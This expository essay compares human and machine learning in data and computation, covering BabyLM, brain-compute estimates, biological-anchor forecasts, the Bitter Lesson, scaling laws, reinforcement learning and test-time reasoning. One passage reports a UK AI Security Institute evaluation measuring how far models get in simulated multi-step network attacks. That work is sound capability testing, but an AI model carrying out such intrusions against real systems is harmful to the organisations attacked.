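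In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained neural networks on pictures as well as words. They used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one boy wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1 per cent of his waking life. One network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the words spoken at the time. Training made the two lists similar when the frame and the utterance belonged together and different otherwise.

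The researchers then had the model match a word, such as "ball", to one of four frames from the boy's videos. It chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a similar model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored only about five percentage points higher. On pictures of unfamiliar objects against a plain background, the score of the model trained on the boy's videos fell to about 35 per cent.

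A network with no built-in knowledge of language can therefore learn what some words refer to from a small part of one child's experience. The main test covered only 22 categories, though, and the model received written transcripts, so it did not have to pick words out of speech. A two-year-old can do that and can also form their own sentences.

### The computation in a brain and in a training run

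The comparison looks quite different when it is about computation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do what a brain does. One of his methods starts with the number of synapses, between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. If each receives a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ such events a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each event gives

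10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Carlsmith also checked this range by scaling up from programs that do the work of a small part of the nervous system, such as the retina, and by calculating how much computation the brain's energy supply could support at the physical limit. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed.

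The result depends heavily on how much one neuron computes. A computer that imitated each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, millisecond by millisecond, with the 10-million-parameter network that copied a pyramidal cell would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, at two FLOP per parameter. With the later 8,000-parameter model, it would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁸. Both figures are probably too high, since most of the brain's neurons are much smaller than pyramidal cells, and a computer may not have to reproduce every change of voltage to do the same job. The thousandfold difference between them gives an idea of how uncertain any single estimate is.

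Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain therefore carries out

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

by about the age of 30. The table sets this beside several training runs. It uses the formula of six FLOP per parameter per token for the BabyLM baseline and for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the Llama 3 family.

| Learner | Language data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Child up to 12 | 24–84 million words | about 4 × 10²³ FLOP |
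| Adult up to about 30 | 60–210 million words at the same rate, plus reading | about 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GPT-BERT baseline, Strict track, 2025 | 100 million words, ten passes | about 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion tokens | about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Largest training runs | mostly undisclosed | probably over 10²⁶ FLOP |

The largest training runs have used at least a hundred times as much computation as the central estimate for a person, and about as much as the estimate at the top of Carlsmith's range. People's advantage over models is therefore much smaller in computation than in data, and they may have no advantage in computation at all.

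A brain does far more computation per word than a language model. By the age of 12, it has carried out at least 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for every word heard, while Meta used about 3 × 10¹² FLOP for each word of Llama 3.1's training text. Much of the brain's computation goes into seeing, moving and staying alive, so only part of it can help with language. But a BabyLM model trains on about as many words as a child hears, with only a tiny fraction of the child's computation. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for not limiting FLOP in the BabyLM challenge.

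More computation can partly make up for a shortage of data. When Gülbahar and colleagues kept the text fixed and enlarged an ordinary transformer, its training loss kept falling, but beyond a certain size its test scores levelled off or got worse because it was overfitting. They then used one block of layers repeatedly, as HRM and TRM do, which adds computation without adding many parameters. On 10 million words, a model that used its block 16 times averaged 46.2 per cent over three tests, compared with 45.1 per cent for the best ordinary transformer. Using the block 32 times was slightly worse than using it 16 times. The gain of about one point is tiny compared with the gap it would have to close.

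### Forecasts based on the brain

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's estimates in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then asked when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it as hardware got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew.

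For the first step, Cotra used several "anchors", each giving a different answer. The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs while growing up. The evolution anchor adds up the activity of all nervous systems over about a billion years, at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP per second, for a total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP. For three more anchors, she assumed that a transformative system would do about as much computation per second as a brain, and used trends in machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. She gave these three a combined weight of 65 per cent, the evolution anchor 10 per cent and the lifetime anchor 5 per cent. Her median forecast was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

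The lifetime anchor assumes a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, but another algorithm might need a million times more computation, or much less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument against the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used a similar comparison to predict machines with human abilities by about 2010.

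Cotra largely agreed about the lifetime anchor and so gave it little weight. Later models have supported that choice. Google's PaLM, released in 2022, was trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023, yet neither could learn a job as a person does. The objection is weaker against the three anchors to which she gave most of the weight, because they base their training requirements on artificial networks. But they still use the brain to estimate the size of the system, and they assume that machine-learning trends continue far beyond the data available in 2020.

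### Evolution as earlier training

The most common reply to the data gap is that a newborn's brain is already the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a network's weights start out random. If those years count as training, a child has had far more training than Llama 3. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has similarly described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution.

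Some animals can walk within hours of birth, which they can hardly have learned from experience. The idea that language is also partly inborn goes back to Noam Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The sentences a child hears are compatible with many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one, so Chomsky concluded that they are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Some researchers consider this refuted because language models learn syntax without such constraints. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because the models that do well have trained on far more text than a person ever encounters. They also argue that the failure of today's small models does not prove that every learner needs inborn grammar.

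Evolution can pass on very little information through the genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 775 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, around a thousand times as much, and its training text takes up tens of terabytes. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and none of it contains English vocabulary. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck". The genome is too small to specify the strength of every synapse, so it has to encode rules for building and adjusting a brain.

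Short rules can be very effective. For example, the code that defines and trains a transformer fits in a few hundred lines. Evolution therefore looks more like engineers trying out many designs and learning rules and keeping the best than like pretraining, which stores facts in billions of weights. Evolution can explain why a child learns quickly from 100 million words, but it doesn't supply the extra words that models train on. The gap in data remains, and most of the explanation for it has to lie in how the child learns.

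People also quickly learn subjects that evolution never prepared them for, such as algebra, chess and driving. A good general method of learning would help with these, whereas inborn knowledge of grammar would not.

### The senses and other people

Another reply is that counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun has put numbers on this. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres. If each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, the child has received

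16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

through the eyes alone. A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, has received 2 × 10¹³, or about a fiftieth as much. In later talks LeCun used one byte per fibre per second, which brings the two totals much closer together.

However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as it was a moment earlier, and an hour spent looking at a wall delivers as many bytes as an hour with a picture book. Blind children receive none of LeCun's 10¹⁵ bytes, yet Mueller and colleagues note that they learn language largely without difficulty, so sight cannot be what makes it possible to learn a language from 100 million words. Sight does seem to make language learning faster, and it may matter a great deal for learning how objects behave, which is what LeCun mainly has in mind.

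So far, experiments with models have found little benefit from adding pictures to text. BabyLM ran a track for text with images in 2024 and 2025, and no entry beat the organisers' baselines in either year. Those models saw still pictures with captions, which are very different from what a child sees in a kitchen while somebody talks about lunch. Charpentier and colleagues also suspect that the image data they supplied held entrants back. Vong and his co-authors came closer to a child's experience, but they tested word meanings and did not test whether pictures reduce the amount of text a model needs to learn grammar.

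Children also learn from people who answer them, correct them and look at what they are looking at. The 2025 Interaction track used a simple version of this kind of learning. In the winning entry, the small model wrote story endings, which a version of Llama scored for coherence, readability and creativity. Gul and colleagues report that no Interaction entry outperformed the Strict track models, which were trained only on text. The organisers have since merged both special tracks into the standard ones.

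It is also unclear how much children depend on speech addressed to them. Bazin and colleagues cite research on the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, whose young children hear very little such speech. They also cite studies of English in which speech addressed to children matters a good deal and overheard speech matters much less. Children's rich environment probably explains some of the gap between them and models, but nobody has yet shown that adding pictures or conversation lets a model learn as well from a thousandth of the text.

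### Learning from examples in a prompt

The last reply is that the fair comparison is between an adult and a trained model, both facing something new. On this view, pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together. A trained language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text it receives when somebody uses it. This in-context learning changes the network's activity but not its weights.

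For some tasks this removes the gap almost entirely. Claude Opus 5, for instance, solves nearly all ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after seeing a few example pairs for each. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, 2023) tests a harder task, learning to translate Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

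The model may have learned less from the grammar than this suggests. Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, found that almost all the benefit came from the book's translated examples rather than its explanations. Still, a few thousand example sentences are a small amount of data.

In-context learning does not explain how a child learns a first language, because a model needs a great deal of data before it can learn in this way. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models with prompts, but found that the models could not reliably learn from them. They cite earlier work in which the attention patterns behind this ability appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child's 100 million words make about 130 million tokens, so even ten passes through them come to only 1.3 billion.

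A model also loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone. Someone who has studied Kalamang for a month still knows some of it the following year. Gemini needs the grammar and the examples again each time, unless its developers add them to its training data. It then learns them through small changes to its weights, which is the slow learning that the reply was meant to set aside.

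## Why more computation improves performance

A network that learns slowly can still learn a great deal if its developers give it enough computation. The best-known argument for relying on computation is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, who devised the TD rule. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin".

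### Sutton's argument

His premise is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan their projects as if it did not. If computers never got faster, the obvious way to improve a program would be to build in what researchers know about the problem. Suppose such a program scores 70 and gains nothing from a faster computer, while a more general one scores 50 and gains 5 points each time computing power doubles. If power doubles every two years, the general program catches up after eight years and then overtakes the other.

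Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go programs had similar success some twenty years later, once they combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods that did much more computation beat entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks that learn their own features now do much better than the detectors for edges and other features that researchers used to design by hand.

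In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation becomes available. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress eventually levels off, and the knowledge may even hold back further progress.

The chess example is not clear-cut, because Deep Blue relied on expert knowledge as well as computation. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature, about rooks placed behind certain pawns, was critically important in the second game against Kasparov. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero started with only the rules and taught itself to play better than any human, as Sutton would expect. But Nielsen guesses that the same approach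 would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. So even if Sutton is right about the long run, his argument may be of little help to someone choosing a method for the next five years.

Sutton argued against building human knowledge into AI, which is different from imitating how people learn. A chess program can be full of experts' rules of thumb without learning as a child does. A program that learned continually from its own experience would follow his advice, because it would contain little human knowledge. He wrote that he wanted AI agents that "can discover like we can", and in 2025 he criticised language models for learning from human text instead of from experience. His essay therefore supports the claim that compute drives progress, but not the claim that human-like learning has nothing to offer.

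### What AlexNet changed

The turning point in computer vision was AlexNet, a convolutional network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Each program could give five labels for a photograph. AlexNet's five labels left out the correct one 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

AlexNet kept the main features of LeCun's 1989 network for reading digits: small receptive fields, shared weights and training by backpropagation. But it had 60 million parameters, up from about 10,000, and learned from 1.2 million photographs rather than about 7,300 digits. Krizhevsky trained it for five or six days on two graphics processors (GPUs) made for video games, using about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

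The methods had improved too. AlexNet used the simple function f that replaces negative totals with zero, which made training several times faster than the smoother functions common at the time. To limit overfitting, its designers randomly switched off units during training and added shifted, flipped and recoloured copies of the photographs. Sara Hooker, the researcher who coined "the hardware lottery", told The Indian Express (2026) that 2012 was a "lucky collision between GPUs and deep neural networks". The large number of ImageNet photographs also mattered, since a network of AlexNet's size would probably have memorised a few thousand pictures without learning much that applied to new ones.

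The largest training runs have probably used at least 200 million times as much computation as AlexNet's. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors available for the same price doubles about every two years, so 14 years of it would multiply computing power by only 128. The rest of the growth came from chips designed for neural networks, from using many thousands of them at once, and from much bigger budgets. The magazine Asterisk reports that, depending on the measure, Moore's law has either stalled or is approaching physical limits. Sutton's premise now depends less on falling prices than on companies' willingness to spend, which depends on what they get for the money.

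### Scaling laws

AlexNet combined more compute, more data and better methods, so its success cannot show how much each contributed. To measure the effect of scale, researchers train many models using nearly the same method and vary their size and the amount of training.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) did this at OpenAI for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their transformers had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and learned from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss fell along smooth curves called power laws. For compute, divided as well as possible between size and training, the curve was

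loss ∝ 1 / compute^0.05

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is good evidence that scale matters more than the details of the layout among transformers, but little evidence about other designs.

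Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers with ten times the compute to make their model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

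Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on how Kaplan's group scheduled its training. Later studies traced much of it to technical choices, such as not counting some parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews those studies and confirms Hoffmann's advice.

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

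where

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. After "She ordered a", many words are possible.
- A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. A sets its size and α how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from having a limited amount of text, with B and β playing the same roles.

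The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the original results off a chart and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of its lead authors confirmed. The corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

It implies that the best use of a training budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The original constants implied about 70.

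The table applies the corrected formula to three models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Each model after the first has a hundred times the compute of the one above it.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |
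| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 |

Going from the 1-billion to the 10-billion model multiplies compute by a hundred and lowers the loss by 0.40. The next hundredfold increase lowers it by only 0.18. The three models typically give the correct token a probability of 8.0, 11.9 and 14.2 per cent, and a perfect model would give it 16.2 per cent. Returns diminish because each hundredfold increase in compute removes about 56 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss, which is smaller each time.

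Extra compute also lowers the loss more when it is divided between parameters and training text. If the developers of the smallest model used a hundredfold increase in compute entirely to add parameters, the loss would fall only to 2.24, because the shortage of text would remain. Using it all to train on more text would give almost the same result.

One theory explains the shape of these curves by how often different patterns occur in text. A model first learns the patterns that matter almost everywhere, such as common words and basic grammar. In this theory, more compute helps because text also contains many rarer patterns, such as the rules of cricket or the side effects of a particular drug, which a model can learn with extra parameters and data. Each rarer pattern improves the prediction of fewer tokens, and if the frequencies fall off in the right way, the total error follows a power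 law.

The formula summarizes experiments and is less reliable outside their range. With the original constants, the predicted loss for the smallest model in the table is the same to two decimal places, but for the largest it is 1.90 instead of 1.96. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that researchers still choose the starting points for the fitting procedure by rule of thumb. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that mostly has smaller errors on the same training runs. In one test, its error on the most distant predictions was less than a sixth of the older formula's.

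### From lower loss to higher scores

Predicting text requires broad knowledge because text covers so many subjects. To predict the next step of a proof or the result of a chemical reaction, a model has to learn some mathematics or chemistry. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes this point and adds that GPT-3's writing was visibly better than GPT-2's, so the improvement went beyond a technical measure.

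A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden jump in a benchmark score. Suppose an answer consists of 20 tokens and is marked correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time, independently, gets the whole answer right about 1 per cent of the time. That rises to 12 per cent when per-token accuracy is 90 per cent, 36 per cent when it is 95 per cent, and 82 per cent when it is 99 per cent. A test that gave credit for each token would show a steady improvement over the same range.

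Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump too. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.34 and a wrong one 0.35 gets the question wrong, and a tiny change in those probabilities can reverse the result. The loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular test. A model could get much better at arithmetic with hardly any effect on its loss, because sums make up so little of the text.

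Small differences in loss can therefore matter a good deal. For Gopher and Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives losses of 2.00 and 1.97, yet their MMLU scores were over seven points apart. The relation between loss and benchmark scores is also hard to predict. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier experiments in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases.

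In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims. The weaker claim is that error falls as a power law of compute, which experiments can test. The stronger claim is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that no experiment could refute this, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. The scaling laws support the weaker claim, but improvement on any particular benchmark still needs separate evidence.

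### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into training models on problems after pretraining and into having them reason before they answer. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining, although more compute in pretraining still helps.

In the first of these stages, the model attempts a problem many times and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on how much data AI needs, describes this as using compute to make data, because the model generates hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task and learns from the ones that pass the check.

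Learning by practice only works if some attempts succeed. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 tries. If it solves the problem 0.01 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 1 per cent, and nearly all the compute is wasted. Pretraining therefore matters even for skills the model will later improve by practice.

The gains can be large. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct answers and the use of a required format, without examples of human reasoning. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

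Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues measured the relation between compute and results more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Their experiments took over 400,000 hours of GPU time. The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)ᵏ)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, M is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 1, M gives 50 per cent of the gain, ten times M gives 91 per cent, and a hundred times M gives 99 per cent. Khatri and colleagues predicted the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part. They also found that some training methods had higher ceilings than others, while many smaller choices affected only how fast the score approached the ceiling. Once a run is near its ceiling, developers need a better method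 or starting model rather than more compute.

### Longer reasoning at the time of answering

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, about two FLOP per parameter. A model with 10 billion parameters that answers in 10 tokens therefore uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a thousand times as many. It can also use its intermediate results, so it can break a problem that is too hard to solve in one step into many short steps.

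A cruder method is to ask the model several times and take the most common answer. The extra computation amplifies whatever tendency the model already has. If each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and the wrong answers are all the same, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time. If the chance is only 40 per cent, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested longer reasoning in *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025). Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, a program added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50 to 57 per cent. The competition has only 30 questions, so the gain was two more correct answers.

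In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute let models use much more computation as they tried to break into simulated networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Using newer models improved results more. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack on a company network, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) completed 9.8.

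Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, believes that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 did not benefit from reasoning for longer than they had in training. If they had trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, they would have done no better with a million. He thinks companies learned to get past this limit only within the last year or so, and perhaps only in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can tell whether it is making progress. Outsiders rarely know how much reasoning a model did in training, so they cannot easily check these claims.

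Both of these later stages help explain why compute can remain important even if larger pretraining runs bring smaller gains. They also depend on someone having found a training method that makes the extra computation useful.

### The human design that remains

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the winning systems still contained a great deal of human ingenuity, which Sutton had overlooked because it had moved into designing networks and preparing their training data. People had designed convolution so that a network would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. They also chose the architecture, and collected and labelled the training pictures. Brooks thought learning everything from data would be wasteful, and pointed out that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts while a human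 brain uses 20.

Later work on vision supports both Sutton and Brooks. In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and has far fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but better after training on about 300 million pictures. A network can learn what convolution builds in, as Sutton would predict, but it needs much more data, as Brooks said.

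Brooks's point about labels seemed to matter less once language models began to learn from ordinary text, which needs no labels. Reinforcement learning has made it matter somewhat more again. According to *The sample efficiency black hole*, each skill developers want a model to have now requires at least hundreds of human experts to write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up rules for marking answers. Companies that supply this work earn billions of dollars a year. Much of the human knowledge that Sutton wanted to keep out of the program now reaches the model through its training data.

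The value of a design can also depend on how much compute is available. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that barely help small models but help large ones a lot. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design that uses only part of the network for each token might save 10 per cent of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but have the same effect as four times the compute at 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers with small computers could have tried such an idea and reasonably given it up. Sutton's history then looks slightly different, because extra computation changed which ideas were useful as well as replacing some ingenuity.

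### The limited stock of text

According to scaling laws, training text should increase along with compute, but the supply of human-written text is limited. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text is about 300 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run that used all of it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 270 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs have probably passed.

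In practice, developers use up text faster. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model that trains for longer costs less every time somebody uses it. Qwen3-8B was trained on 4,500 tokens per parameter, and its training text equals about an eighth of Epoch's estimate of the text available.

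A shortage of text may nevertheless matter less than it appears to. In the corrected formula, the extra loss from limited text is 0.032 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.011 at 300 trillion, so twenty times as much text would lower the loss by only 0.021. These amounts of text are far beyond the range in which anyone tested the formula, and a small difference in loss can still matter, since the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla was about the same size. But the formula suggests that the returns from adding ordinary text could diminish before the text runs out.

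Developers can also reuse text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes through the same text worked almost as well as new text, after which the benefit faded. Developers can generate new data too, as in reinforcement learning. The newsletter AI Snake Oil expected this to work for Go, where a program can play against itself, and possibly for writing code, but not in most fields. Developers use the method on mathematics and programming problems whose answers can be checked, which fits that expectation. It is harder to show that it works for open-ended tasks, such as giving good advice, because no program can mark the answers reliably.

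Bengio and colleagues say that shortages of data and energy, among other things, could slow progress by 2030, but they also consider it plausible that progress will continue at its recent pace or speed up. So far developers have responded to the limited stock of text by spending more on other kinds of data, and *The sample efficiency black hole* attributes most of the recent improvement to this spending.

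### Hooker on declining returns

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker asked whether bigger is always better. In her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that smaller models now regularly beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an essay about her argument, she found the same trend in two years of entries to a public ranking of open models. She attributes this to better training methods, such as learning from larger models' outputs, and adds that scaling laws reliably predict only the pretraining loss.

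Comparing models by size exaggerates the difference in compute. Falcon 180B has over 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so Falcon took about five times as much. Llama's better performance is still evidence of better methods and data, though a good part of it may come from longer training.

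These pairs also compare an older large model with a newer small one, so they show that methods have improved, but not that size has stopped mattering among models built at the same time. In the Llama 3.1 family, all trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 69.4, 83.6 and 87.3 per cent on MMLU. The gains diminished with size, as the first increase, nearly ninefold, added 14 points and the second, nearly sixfold, added four. Some of that slowdown comes from the test, since a model that already answers most questions correctly has less room to improve.

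In 2026 Hooker put the case more strongly. She told The Indian Express that scaling laws "are broken now", and Hindustan Times that the transformer is "saturated". In Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026), she also predicted that no leading company would quadruple the size of its model in the next year. Her start-up, Adaption Labs, is developing an alternative to ever larger models, so she has a commercial interest in being right. The prediction will be hard to check, because leading companies rarely publish the sizes of their models.

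*When will language models be good enough?* also supports her claim that small models are catching up. It cites many reports that recent open models running on ordinary home computers are nearly as useful for programming as the best closed models of late 2025. The claim that scaling has broken down is harder to reconcile with other evidence from the same year. Bengio and colleagues still find gains from larger pretraining runs, and Tillman thinks longer reasoning has probably sped up progress overall.

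Much of the disagreement disappears if "scaling" means only making models bigger. Hooker herself expects gains from using more compute while a model is answering. She told Hindustan Times that about 90 per cent of people's requests to AI are simple, and that a model should use less compute on those and more on the difficult ones. She is criticising how companies allocate compute, and she assumes that hard problems benefit from more of it.

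## How the credit divides between compute and algorithms

Hooker credits better methods with much of the progress that others attribute to scale. To compare the two, researchers have collected data on the performance of many systems and the computation each used. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers five fields in this way, most of which have little to do with deep learning.

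| Field | Data points | What went with ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 more rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 more rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 | about a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

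A chess player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80 per cent against them. The gains in the table are steady, but each one takes ten times as much computing power as the last.

The last column shows the correlation between performance and computing power, but methods also improved over the same decades. In the weather data, the calendar year accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in computing power (on a logarithmic scale), so a steady improvement in methods would look almost the same on a chart as the growth in computing power. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use faster machines.

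In chess, computing power and better programming both clearly had large effects, and they rose together. If computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation, only 12 per cent seems to be left for better programming. Yet Thompson and his co-authors also cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power. Old programs also play much better on modern machines.

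The protein-folding result is even weaker. The researchers reviewed around 200 papers but could work out the computing power used for only five systems. Two of these were DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, which differ in design as well as in computing power.

Thompson and colleagues defend a causal interpretation of their charts with other evidence. Weather forecasters test whether a faster computer would help by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours, and they use the results to argue for funding. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, which they would hardly have done if the machines did not help. This is good evidence that more computing power improves performance, but it does not show that computing power caused 88 per cent of the progress.

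### Compute-equivalent gain

A cleaner comparison holds performance fixed and asks how much compute two methods need to reach it. Suppose an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because switching to it is worth as much as having four times the compute:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs

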